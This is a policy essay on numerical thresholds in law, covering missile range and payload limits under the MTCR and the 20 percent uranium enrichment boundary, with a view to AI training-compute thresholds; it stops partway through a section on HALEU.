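# Numerical Thresholds in Export Control and Hazardous Materials Law as Precedents for AI

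## What a numerical threshold does in law

A numerical threshold is a number in a rule at which a legal duty or restriction begins. Speed limits and blood-alcohol limits are familiar examples, and laws on dangerous goods contain many more. Governments restrict missile exports by range and uranium exports by isotopic composition, and they require factories to report a chemical once the stock on site exceeds a certain weight. An owner or seller who crosses a threshold may have to file a form, post a guard or get a license, and in some cases must stop the activity.

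Lawyers distinguish rules, such as numerical thresholds, from standards, which describe the forbidden conduct only in general terms. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) repeat the textbook example of a rule that prohibits driving "in excess of 55 miles per hour" and a standard that prohibits driving "at an excessive speed". The standard is closer to what the legislator cares about, but the rule is easier to obey because a driver can read the speed off the dashboard.

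### The five parts of a threshold

Suppose a country has a law on tarvene, an invented solvent that gives off toxic smoke when it burns. The operator of any site with more than 500 kilograms of tarvene must notify the fire authority within 30 days. The environment minister may change the 500-kilogram threshold by order after a public consultation.

This small law has all five parts. The metric, or the quantity measured, is mass in kilograms. The number is 500. The counting unit is the site, so inspectors add up all the tarvene inside one fence and compare the total with 500. (Other laws count by person, by country or by product.) The duty triggered by crossing the number is to notify. The procedure for changing the number is the minister's order.

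The other parts of a threshold rule can matter just as much as the number, though public argument tends to focus on the number. One of those parts is the metric, which defines what is counted. A tank with 2,000 kilograms of a 20 percent tarvene solution contains 400 kilograms of tarvene. The tank is under a 500-kilogram threshold if the law counts only the pure chemical, but at four times the threshold if the law counts the full weight of any mixture that contains tarvene.

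The unit of counting also affects whether a threshold applies. If a notification threshold is above 400 kilograms and applies to each site separately, a company can hold 400 kilograms at each of ten sites, four tonnes in total, without notifying anyone. If it spread out its stock to avoid notification, it was splitting, which means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. Legislators can address this with an aggregation rule, which requires separate holdings, shipments or runs to be added together before the total is compared with the threshold.

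Whether a threshold is too low depends on the duty it triggers. A 500-kilogram threshold is mild if a plant that exceeds it must only send a letter to the fire authority, but severe if the plant must close.

### Why lawmakers use numbers

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, the legal scholar Colin Diver (1983) compares three ways to write a rule on when airline pilots must retire. The policymaker in his example wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. The first version bars pilots from commercial flying once they turn sixty, as an American rule then did. The second forbids anyone to fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third consists of tables that disqualify pilots with particular combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors.

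Diver compares the drafts on transparency (whether the words have one settled meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them easily) and congruence (whether the results match the policy). No draft is best on all three. The age limit is perfectly clear but grounds many pilots who should keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" draft seems to match the policy, but officials will interpret it differently from one another. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

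A numerical threshold makes the law more certain. Under a fixed retirement age, a pilot knows years in advance when their career will end. Compliance is easy to check, since a birth certificate settles the matter, and fewer people attempt evasion or litigation when the answer is obvious. A transparent rule also promotes equal treatment, because it fixes in advance who counts as being in the same position and removes the individual official's discretion over the outcome. Diver expects the pull toward transparent rules to be especially strong for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, and one of his examples is the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals.

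Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, also argues that rules usually take more work to create than standards, because someone has to settle their content beforehand, but less work afterwards, when people have to figure out what the law requires and courts have to apply it to past conduct. A numerical threshold should therefore be worth the initial work where the same question comes up thousands of times a year, as it does at a customs post. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes a similar case for its export regulations in their introduction, *Part 730*. It acknowledges that readers may find the technical detail intimidating, but argues that precise parameters let exporters classify their own goods, whereas vaguer criteria would leave them dependent on officials' rulings.

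The savings are not guaranteed, because a threshold that looks arbitrary attracts petitions for exemption. Diver warns that processing them can use many of the resources a vaguer rule would have needed.

### Proxies and the two errors

An age limit for pilots uses age as a proxy for danger, which lawmakers cannot measure directly, even though no pilot becomes dangerous just by turning a certain age. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, argue that vast parts of regulatory law, perhaps most of it, work this way. A speed limit substitutes for a ban on unsafe driving, a blood-alcohol limit for a ban on driving drunk, and a minimum voting age for a test of maturity.

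Every proxy produces two kinds of error. It covers some harmless cases, such as the fit pilot of sixty-one (over-inclusion), and misses some dangerous ones, such as the pilot of fifty with a failing heart (under-inclusion). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Lowering the age limit to fifty-five, for example, would keep more unfit pilots from flying but also ground more fit ones. Reducing both errors together requires a better metric, and better metrics tend to be more complicated, like Diver's third draft.

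Over-inclusion is more tolerable when the burden on the people wrongly included is light. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe the American requirement to report carrying more than $10,000 in cash across the border. Carrying the money is legal, but the law requires a report because people with that much cash are much more likely than other travelers to be laundering money or trafficking drugs. An innocent traveler who complies loses a few minutes. Florida's cocaine law was far harsher on the people it misclassified. It treated possession of more than 28 grams as trafficking, without proof of a sale, so a heavy user with a large private supply was legally a trafficker.

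Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that Illinois, which required proof of an intent to sell, was fairer than Florida, because Illinois courts let jurors infer the intent from the quantity. Jurors could draw the same inference as the Florida legislature, but out of public view. This seems right, and it probably holds well beyond drug cases. Officials who apply a vague standard to many similar cases are likely to settle on a working number anyway, and the people whose cases they decide will not know what it is.

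Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that proxy rules raise the risk of convicting someone who did nothing really wrong. If 99 percent of those who break a proxy rule are also doing the real wrong behind it, and courts convict at 99 percent certainty, the chance that a convicted person did nothing really wrong is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2 percent. That is about double the figure for a law aimed at the wrong itself. They answer mostly that a published number gives fair warning. For a while, the US Supreme Court tried to require more than fair warning. In 1973 it struck down a Connecticut rule that classed students as non-residents because of an earlier out-of-state address, since the rule gave them no chance to prove otherwise. Within two years it had abandoned the doctrine, having recognized that virtually all legislation classifies imprecisely.

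Another objection to thresholds is that a small difference in quantity can abruptly change the legal outcome. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls a law smooth when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the outcome, and bumpy when a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes none. The tarvene law is bumpy because a site with 501 kilograms has a duty and a site with 499 has none. If the right figure were 450, every site between 450 and 500 would escape the duty entirely, whereas a fee per kilogram set slightly wrong would be only slightly wrong for everybody. Kolber worries more that people often draw such lines with little information about the effects of putting them in one place rather than another. Most of his examples come from criminal law, where a misplaced line can mean decades in prison, while crossing the tarvene line only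 creates a duty to send a letter.

### Export controls and their vocabulary

Many of the best-documented thresholds are in export control, the law states use to supervise what leaves their territory. Much of it concerns dual-use goods. A 2026 backgrounder by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes these as items designed for civilian purposes that can also help to develop, produce or use conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction. An export license is a government's authorization for a particular export or other regulated transaction. A control list is the official catalogue of items that may need a license, and many of its entries describe a product and then give technical thresholds. The test for needing a license can simply be whether the product is on a list, as in the UK government's *UK strategic export controls 2025*.

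The American version has an extra step, a Country Chart that shows which destinations require a license for a given item on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. According to BIS, a relatively small percentage of the exports under its rules require a license application.

Two kinds of rule reduce the list's errors. A license exception lets an exporter ship a listed item without a license under stated conditions, which reduces some of the over-inclusion. A catch-all clause addresses under-inclusion by extending controls below the threshold when the intended use or user is dangerous. For example, an ordinary pump that no list mentions may still need a license if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant.

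Crossing a threshold in this system usually sends the case to an official, who judges the buyer and the likely use. The system therefore uses a rule to select cases and something closer to a standard to decide them. Diver's analysis predicts roughly this arrangement. He expected drafters of licensing criteria to give more weight to congruence and less to transparency than drafters of outright prohibitions, because licensing officials have to predict future conduct in complicated cases.

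Supplier countries agree on common lists and guidelines through informal groups called multilateral export regimes. The four main ones are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that members decide by consensus, that their decisions are politically but not legally binding, and that each state carries them out through its own law.

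The lists are minutely technical. On Diver's account they should be vague, because large groups with divergent values find it easier to agree on open-ended words than on exact figures. The most likely reason for the detail is that dozens of national licensing offices have to apply the lists separately, and each would read a phrase like "advanced machine tool" differently. BIS similarly says that specificity keeps international practice uniform and the "playing field" level for exporters.

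Numerical thresholds can be hard to change once they are law. Diver observed that amending a rule is costly and that losses accumulate while a faulty rule stays in force. The pilots' age limit dated from 1959, and its text was virtually identical in 1982. Change is harder still in regimes that require consensus, because one member can block it. Russia belongs to three of the four export control regimes and, according to SIPRI, has been vetoing new entries on their lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records that small updates were still adopted in 2025. But a growing number of states, and the European Union, have adopted blocked Wassenaar proposals on their own.

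### Two technical metrics

Enrichment is the percentage of uranium that is uranium-235, the fissile isotope, whose nuclei split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise this percentage. The leftover material, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, is called depleted uranium.

The usual metric for computing is the arithmetic operation, such as one addition or multiplication. The operations that matter most here involve floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 6.02 × 10²³. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A law can count operations per second, which measures how fast a machine is, or total operations,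 which measures how much work it has done. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes 10²¹ in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Laws on AI now use thresholds in total operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how regulators in the United States and the European Union adopted the number of operations spent on training a model as a way to pick out models for scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats that number as an imperfect indicator of a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect indicator of its risk.

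### Where the number comes from

A harm-based threshold is derived from the amount of something needed to cause a stated harm. For tarvene, the fire authority might calculate how much would have to burn for the smoke to be lethal at the nearest houses, 200 meters from a typical site. If the answer is 1,000 kilograms, the authority might halve it for safety and set the threshold at 500. Critics can dispute the choice of harm, the smoke model, and the safety margin. But the derivation depends on chemistry and distance, so the threshold doesn't have to change when a rival firm in another country starts selling tarvene.

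An availability-based threshold is set according to what buyers can already obtain elsewhere, so that it restricts only items the government can actually withhold. Suppose a government wants to keep precise machine tools from a hostile state, and three foreign companies already sell that state tools accurate to ten micrometers. If the government banned exports at that accuracy, the state could still buy such tools, and domestic firms would lose sales. The government therefore restricts only tools more accurate than anything the foreign companies offer. When those companies improve their tools, it has to relax the limit or keep an ineffective control. The American export regulations have a separate part for determining whether an item is available from foreign sources.

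The two ways of deriving a threshold support different conclusions about danger. If a harm-based threshold was calculated soundly, anything far above it can cause the harm in question. Being above an availability-based threshold does not show this. A tool that was above last year's threshold and is below this year's can make the same weapon parts as before, but the government can no longer withhold it. A harm-based threshold, however, can be correct about the danger and still be useless as an export control if everyone who might do the harm already has the goods.

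Limits on missile range, uranium enrichment and chemical stocks are mainly harm-based, while those on encryption key length and computer speed are mainly availability-based. Few are purely one or the other, because negotiators bargain over figures and like round ones. A fair test of which kind a threshold mostly is, regardless of the purpose stated in its preamble, is whether officials have revised it because of new evidence about the harm or because of a new supplier.

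## Missile range and payload limits

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), one of the four main export control regimes, limits exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 countries announced it in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. They share a short set of guidelines and a long technical annex.

The annex has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload (a warhead or any other cargo) of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometers, together with major subsystems such as rocket stages and guidance sets. It includes satellite launchers because, according to the MTCR's summary, their technology is virtually identical to that of a ballistic missile. Members apply a presumption of denial to all these goods, which means they refuse export applications except in exceptional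 cases. They have also agreed not to export factories for making Category I goods at all.

Category II is looser. It lists engines, propellants, test equipment and other items, most of which also have civilian uses, and members decide case by case whether to export them. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to make it.

### Where 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms came from

*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes a later explanation of both numbers by Richard Speier, one of the main American negotiators. He said that 500 kilograms is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and that 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the most compact theaters of war where the negotiators thought nuclear weapons were likely to be used.

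Speier also wrote a case study of the negotiation, and *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief by Tom Karako of the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints the relevant passage. A Defense Department working group tentatively settled on the figures on June 3, 1983, almost four years before the regime existed. The payload figure came from a staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group cautiously chose a number near the low end of that estimate. For the range, the group considered Korea, where a planner would want to keep missiles well back from the demilitarized zone and still hit targets well beyond it. This required a range of about 300 kilometers.

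The group also had an accuracy criterion. It wanted to control missiles with a circular error probable of 10 kilometers at full range, meaning that half the shots would land within 10 kilometers of the target. An error of about that size was the smallest that would significantly reduce the damage from a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a sprawling city. Governments eventually defined a complete Category I missile by range and payload alone. That definition is easier to apply, but it also covers missiles too inaccurate to threaten a city reliably.

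Both numbers are based on harm, but not on harm alone. In *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Ozga (1994) cites a Canadian government release that gives much the same reasons as Speier and adds that 300 kilometers was a convenient and achievable figure for an international agreement. This makes sense because, according to CSIS, the Soviet Scud was the only widely proliferated ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987. A much lower threshold would have covered smaller systems that, as Ozga notes, the members regularly sold to outsiders.

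### Trading range for payload

A missile does not have one range. With a lighter warhead the same engine accelerates it to a higher speed, so it flies farther. An invented missile shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that it weighs 1,200 kilograms empty, carries 2,100 kilograms of propellant, and expels its exhaust at 2,300 meters per second. Its final speed is

v = 2,300 × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the propellant runs out).

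If we ignore air resistance, the curvature of the Earth and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, the greatest range is roughly v² ÷ 9.81 meters. With an 800-kilogram payload the two masses are 4,100 and 2,000 kilograms, the speed is about 1,650 meters per second, and the range is about 280 kilometers. Other payloads give other ranges:

| Payload | Approximate range |
|---|---|
| 200 kg | 450 km |
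| 500 kg | 350 km |
| 800 kg | 280 km |
| 1,000 kg | 240 km |

A manufacturer could accurately advertise this missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometers, which would appear to be under the range limit, or 200 kilograms for 450 kilometers, which would appear to be under the payload limit. The same missile can carry a crude nuclear weapon 350 kilometers.

Range and payload have to be assessed together. Since range falls steadily as payload rises, it is enough to calculate how far the missile would fly with exactly 500 kilograms on board. If that distance is 300 kilometers or more, the missile belongs in Category I. CSIS describes the test as what a missile is "inherently capable" of, whatever load the customer plans to put on it.

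The same test produces some odd results, including limits on defensive weapons. Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor is built to destroy ballistic missiles in flight, but someone could in principle turn its booster into an offensive missile. For years a restrictive reading of the MTCR prevented Israel from selling the interceptor abroad, though Germany is now buying it.

### The revision after the Gulf War

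After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for various missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than a crude nuclear bomb, so there was no basis for applying the 500-kilogram payload threshold to them. A missile well below the Category I threshold could still deliver nerve agent to a city.

The members responded in 1992 and 1993 with three changes, which Spector describes. They widened the regime's stated purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They added Item 19 to the annex, which requires a license for missiles with a range of 300 kilometers or more, regardless of payload. Item 19 is in Category II, so it brings a review but no presumption of denial. The members also added an intent clause, which extends the presumption of denial to any missile or annex item that the exporting government judges to be intended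 for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

The intent clause sets no minimum range, so it can cover a missile with a range of 100 kilometers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members must also require a license for an item not listed in the annex once the government has told the exporter that the item may be meant for such a delivery system. These catch-all clauses cover much of what a range limit misses, but they only work if a government knows, or strongly suspects, what the buyer is planning. Ozga, writing soon after the revision, listed inconsistent implementation and vague guidelines among the regime's weaknesses, and a clause that depends on each government's judgment was unlikely to fix either.

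### Missiles designed to the limit

Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a short-range ballistic missile, has a published range of 280 kilometers and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under the Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds of 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms. The version in Russian service flies farther, with estimates of up to about 500 kilometers.

The early BrahMos, a cruise missile developed by Russia and India, had a published range of 290 kilometers and a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms. The warhead was light enough that Category I was probably never the main difficulty, but its range also kept the missile out of the range-only entry. After India joined the MTCR in 2016, versions with ranges of more than 400 kilometers followed, which suggests that the original figure reflected the regime's limits more than the engine's capability.

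These cases are too few to show that missile designs bunch just below the legal limit, but they show designers treating the limit as a specification, as chip designers later did. A missile with a range of 290 kilometers can reach nearly every target that one with a range of 300 can.

The dispute over China's M-11 ballistic missile was about the trade-off between range and payload. The M-11 is usually listed with a range of about 280 to 300 kilometers and a payload of 800 kilograms, close to the invented missile above. China maintained that the M-11 was outside the regime's limits. American officials replied that it could carry 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometers. China accepted inherent capability as the test in a joint statement with the United States in October 1994. Spector lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer the M-11 to Pakistan among the regime's successes, while Ozga credits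 the regime only with delaying the sale. Ozga's more cautious wording has held up better, since American intelligence publicly reported in 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s.

### Moving the line for drones without amending it

The 1987 definition covers unmanned aircraft as well as rockets, but the regime exempts manned aircraft. A fighter jet can carry far more than 500 kilograms for far more than 300 kilometers without facing a presumption of denial, while a large surveillance drone with the same capacity falls into Category I. This mattered little when few countries wanted such drones, but by the late 2010s there was a large market for them, and China, which is not a member of the regime, was selling into it.

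In March 2018 the United States proposed treating drones other than cruise missiles as Category II if their maximum speed was below 800 kilometers per hour. Speed was a new metric for complete systems, and it served as a proxy for how much an aircraft resembles a cruise missile. The proposal went through five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and American officials revised it repeatedly, but they did not get the consensus required to change the annex.

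On July 24, 2020, the United States adopted the speed limit on its own. Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state responsible, gave the official defense in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that a presumption of denial, unlike a prohibition, can be overcome by sufficient reasons, just as the presumption of innocence can, and that the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government. He said the United States was announcing in advance one set of circumstances in which it would consider the presumption overcome. It would still review each sale, demand assurances about use, and refuse to export production facilities.

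Ford is right about the wording, but his analogy to the presumption of innocence is weaker than he suggests. A court overcomes that presumption with evidence about one defendant, whereas the 2020 policy used a number to overcome the presumption of denial for a whole class of aircraft. In practice, the United States had a new threshold, while the published one remained 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms. An exporter who relied on the annex alone would have misjudged which drones Washington was prepared to sell.

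Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them later for conventionally armed missiles. Something close to this happened, though through US policy rather than the MTCR. In January 2025, a memorandum from President Biden gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles as well as drones, to certain partners. According to the Arms Control Association, it loosened a 1993 policy and allowed support for other members' military missile programs. The trade law firm ST&R notes that it also made case-by-case approval of launch technology possible for selected foreign space programs. The memorandum kept the presumption of denial and the bar on exporting production facilities, and the United States would still generally not help non-members acquire Category I military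 missiles.

The second Trump administration went further on September 15, 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone export requests much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. The 2020 speed limit lost most of its importance because the new policy did not depend on a drone's speed. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the decision would allow the sale of more than 100 large armed MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia.

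In January 2026, BIS also removed the license requirement for commercial drones with an endurance of less than one hour when they go to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, explaining that such drones were broadly available from foreign suppliers. It made certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers eligible for a license exception for buyers in a narrower group of allies and partners. Sputnik's *White House: US Plans to Simplify Arms Exports to Allies* (2026), a report from Russia's state news agency, describes an August 2026 White House strategy that would allow the government to further relax controls on missile technology exports.

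The reason for revising the limits has changed since the Gulf War. In 1993 the members reacted to evidence about the harm Iraq's warheads could do. Since 2020 the United States has made its decisions on drones in response to competing suppliers. The number in the annex has stayed the same, but the United States, at least, now bases its treatment of drones largely on their availability from other suppliers rather than on the harm they could do.

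### China's revision of October 2026

China agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines, but it controls drones through a national list that it can rewrite by announcement. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) revised the list on October 19, effective November 18, in Announcement No. 49, issued jointly with the customs administration and a military procurement department. Drones that can fly under control beyond the operator's natural line of sight now need a license if they can stay in the air for three hours or more. Those that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours remain controlled if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometers per hour, but their exporters need only file the required information before each shipment to get an export certificate.

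China's stated reason resembles the American one. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that some once-advanced drones are now mass consumer products, and that the changes reflected what industry had reported about the technology. But the announcement keeps a 300-kilometer range limit for drones that the endurance rules do not cover, and it controls drones that can carry spraying systems of more than 80 liters, which could disperse a chemical or biological agent.

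China changed the published parameters, so an exporter can read the current rule in the list. The United States could not do this with the MTCR annex because it needed the agreement of 34 other governments. The Chinese announcement also covers products designed to fall just short of the limits. Exporters whose goods are outside the list but have specifications close to it must declare those specifications to customs, which can hold the shipment while it questions the exporter. A drone with an endurance of two hours and 55 minutes, for example, may avoid the full license but would still face customs scrutiny.

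### Has the regime worked?

Spector argues that the missile control regime has worked, mainly by pointing to programs that ended. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up a joint missile, the Condor II, in 1990, and Taiwan abandoned a satellite launcher program the same year. Brazil ended two missile programs in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up its ballistic missile and a related launcher in 1994. Several Eastern European states eliminated their Category I missiles, and Libya agreed in 2003 to eliminate its own. By 2018 Spector counted only ten states with both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles, and the great majority of countries had neither.

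Spector concedes that outside events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and changes of government, helped in nearly all of these cases. Nobody can say how many of the programs would have ended anyway. There is still decent evidence that a shared standard gave diplomats something definite to ask for when an opportunity arose. Karako says in the discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that the MTCR's criteria were the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep, and the UN Security Council used the MTCR's annex to define its embargoes on Iran and North Korea. Those two countries nevertheless built up large arsenals, as did Israel, Pakistan and India, all while outside the regime.

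Karako accepts much of this history but argues for radical reform because he thinks the conditions behind the early successes have gone. In 1987 the United States and its allies dominated the technology, and a missile program was good evidence that a country wanted nuclear weapons, since missiles were too inaccurate to be useful without a very large explosion. Precise guidance has since made missiles with ordinary warheads useful. He argues that refusing to sell to friendly countries has encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries and left customers to buy from China. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, while keeping the annex as a guide to what adversaries should not get.

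The argument is most convincing for drones, because buyers refused by the United States can clearly buy them elsewhere. It is less convincing for ballistic missiles. Iran and North Korea have supplied them to Russia, but this does not show that an ordinary buyer can obtain a Category I missile as easily as a Turkish drone. Better guidance also has not made crude nuclear weapons heavier, so a missile bought for conventional use can still carry one.

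Karako answers that allies who lack conventional missiles may want nuclear weapons instead. South Korea's experience partly supports this. In 1979, a separate agreement with the United States limited its missiles to a range of 180 kilometers. The two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometers (in 1997 according to CSIS, in 2001 according to Spector) and to 800 in 2012, then abolished it in 2021. South Korea now has a large conventional missile force and no nuclear weapons. But it also has an American security guarantee, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen if suppliers dropped the presumption for countries without one.

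## The 20 percent uranium enrichment boundary and negotiated caps

The main legal boundary for uranium is 20 percent enrichment. Uranium below that level is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at or above it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium is typically enriched above 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, classes LEU as "indirect use material". In its view, nobody could make a nuclear explosive from LEU without enriching it further or turning it into another element in a reactor.

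The amount of uranium needed for a weapon rises steadily as enrichment falls, with no abrupt change at 20 percent, until it becomes impractically large. The 20 percent figure dates to 1954, when an American official had to decide which reactor fuel the United States could export. He considered uranium enriched to just under 20 percent safe only in limited amounts.

### Hafstad's two limits

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the origin of the 20 percent limit. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share material for peaceful uses. In August 1954, the National Security Council recommended helping other countries build research reactors, with fuel "of less than weapons grade". Weapons grade had no official definition, so Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor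 development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a memorandum to provide one.

The harm Hafstad considered was a single weapon with a yield of one kiloton, equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT. That is much less than the 15 to 20 kilotons of the first nuclear weapons, but about a hundred times the yield of the largest conventional bombs. No foreign country was to receive enough uranium for even one such weapon. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had advised that uranium of 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, so Hafstad treated everything up to 10 percent as "safe in any quantity". A country could also have uranium of between 10 and 20 percent, but only if its total holding stayed within

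M = 2 ÷ C^1.7 kilograms,

where C is the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235. At 20 percent, C is 0.2 and 0.2^1.7 is about 0.065, so the limit is 2 ÷ 0.065, or about 31 kilograms. At 93 percent, the enrichment of American research reactor fuel at the time, 0.93^1.7 is about 0.88 and the limit is about 2.3 kilograms. Hafstad had no intention of exporting uranium of 93 percent, but the figure shows how quickly the permitted mass falls as enrichment rises.

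The limit applied to a country's whole stock, an aggregation rule that prevented a government from getting around it by ordering fuel for several reactors separately. It was also cautious by later standards, since the IAEA's present reference amount for one device, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, is 4 to 12 times Hafstad's figures. The limit was weakest at 10 percent enrichment, where the formula would have allowed about 100 kilograms and the memorandum allowed any amount. Hafstad acknowledged that the formula had limited use at low enrichments.

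A threshold based only on harm would probably have been set at 10 percent. Brown and Glaser conclude that Hafstad chose 20 percent to protect reactor performance and cost, and added the mass limit to offset the extra risk. Fuel enriched to 20 percent would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than the fuel in American reactors, which he thought "should not result in large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". The United States also had a commercial interest, because a country that bought an American research reactor might later buy American power reactors.

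### How the mass limit disappeared

Hafstad expected most customers to want very small reactors, many of which could run on 10 percent fuel. He thought 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would supply between three and fifty of them. American companies instead sold several larger reactors, which typically held 20 to 30 kilograms of 20 percent uranium. A single reactor used up most of a country's allowance, and refueling it while the spent fuel was still on site would exceed the limit. Germany and Japan, which were each building more than one research facility, would have passed 31 kilograms quickly.

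In 1958 the United States abandoned the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapon-grade uranium. Hafstad's formula would have allowed about 2 kilograms of it per country, too little to run any reactor in the megawatt range, so the formula no longer had a practical use. Most existing reactors switched from low-enriched to highly enriched uranium. Some operators later said they had not considered other fuels. American exports reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 and totaled almost 18 tons by 1978.

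India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made the US government much more worried about this trade. In 1978 the United States started a program to return research reactors to LEU. LEU contains less uranium-235 per kilogram and a reactor core has a fixed volume, so researchers developed denser fuels that fit more uranium into the same space. American HEU exports fell from nearly 700 kilograms in 1978 to about 160 in 1990, and there were none in 1995 or 1996.

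The program restored the 20 percent boundary but not the mass limit. In 1980 an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle described enrichment of 20 percent or less as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. Hafstad's claim had covered only the permitted amount of 20 percent uranium; he wrote that a weapon made from that amount would "require the utmost ingenuity". The missing mass limit mattered little for decades, because few places held large amounts of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent.

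### Why most of the work comes before 20 percent

A country that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade, which is around 90 percent. The 20 percent boundary can mislead people about this, because someone who compares 20 with 90 might think the country has done less than a quarter of the work.

An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. For a given type of centrifuge, the SWU required determine how many machines a plant needs and for how long. The standard formula is

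S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

where P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are their uranium-235 fractions. The feed must contain all the uranium-235 that ends up in the other two streams, so F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w).

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium of 0.711 percent and leaves tails of 0.3 percent. It needs 218.2 kilograms of feed and discards 217.2 kilograms. The work is 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU. On the way there, the plant would have to produce about 4.6 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, which takes about 174 SWU. That is 90 percent of the total. The same calculation for other stopping points gives:

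| Enrichment reached | Uranium left to process | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 64% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% |
| 10% | 9.2 kg | 83% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% |

Atom counts help explain why most of the enrichment work comes before 20 percent. For every atom of uranium-235, natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 20 percent has four. By that point the plant has removed 136 of the 140 unwanted atoms, so each later step handles far less material. The exact share of the work done before 20 percent depends on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails, but the general pattern stays the same.

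A single enrichment threshold is therefore used to address two dangers. The first is that someone uses the material in a weapon without enriching it further, and a boundary somewhere between 10 and 20 percent is at least defensible for that case. The second is that a state with centrifuges enriches it further to weapons grade. The 20 percent boundary comes very late in that process, since even producing ordinary reactor fuel takes more than half of the total enrichment work.

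### The dispute over HALEU

The forgotten mass limit became important again when companies began to design power reactors that need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Some writers define HALEU as uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, while others start at 10 percent. Small reactors lose a larger share of their neutrons, so more highly enriched fuel makes them easier to design. Most designers favor 19.75 percent, slightly below the 20 percent boundary, just as the makers of export missiles favored ranges slightly below 300 kilometers.

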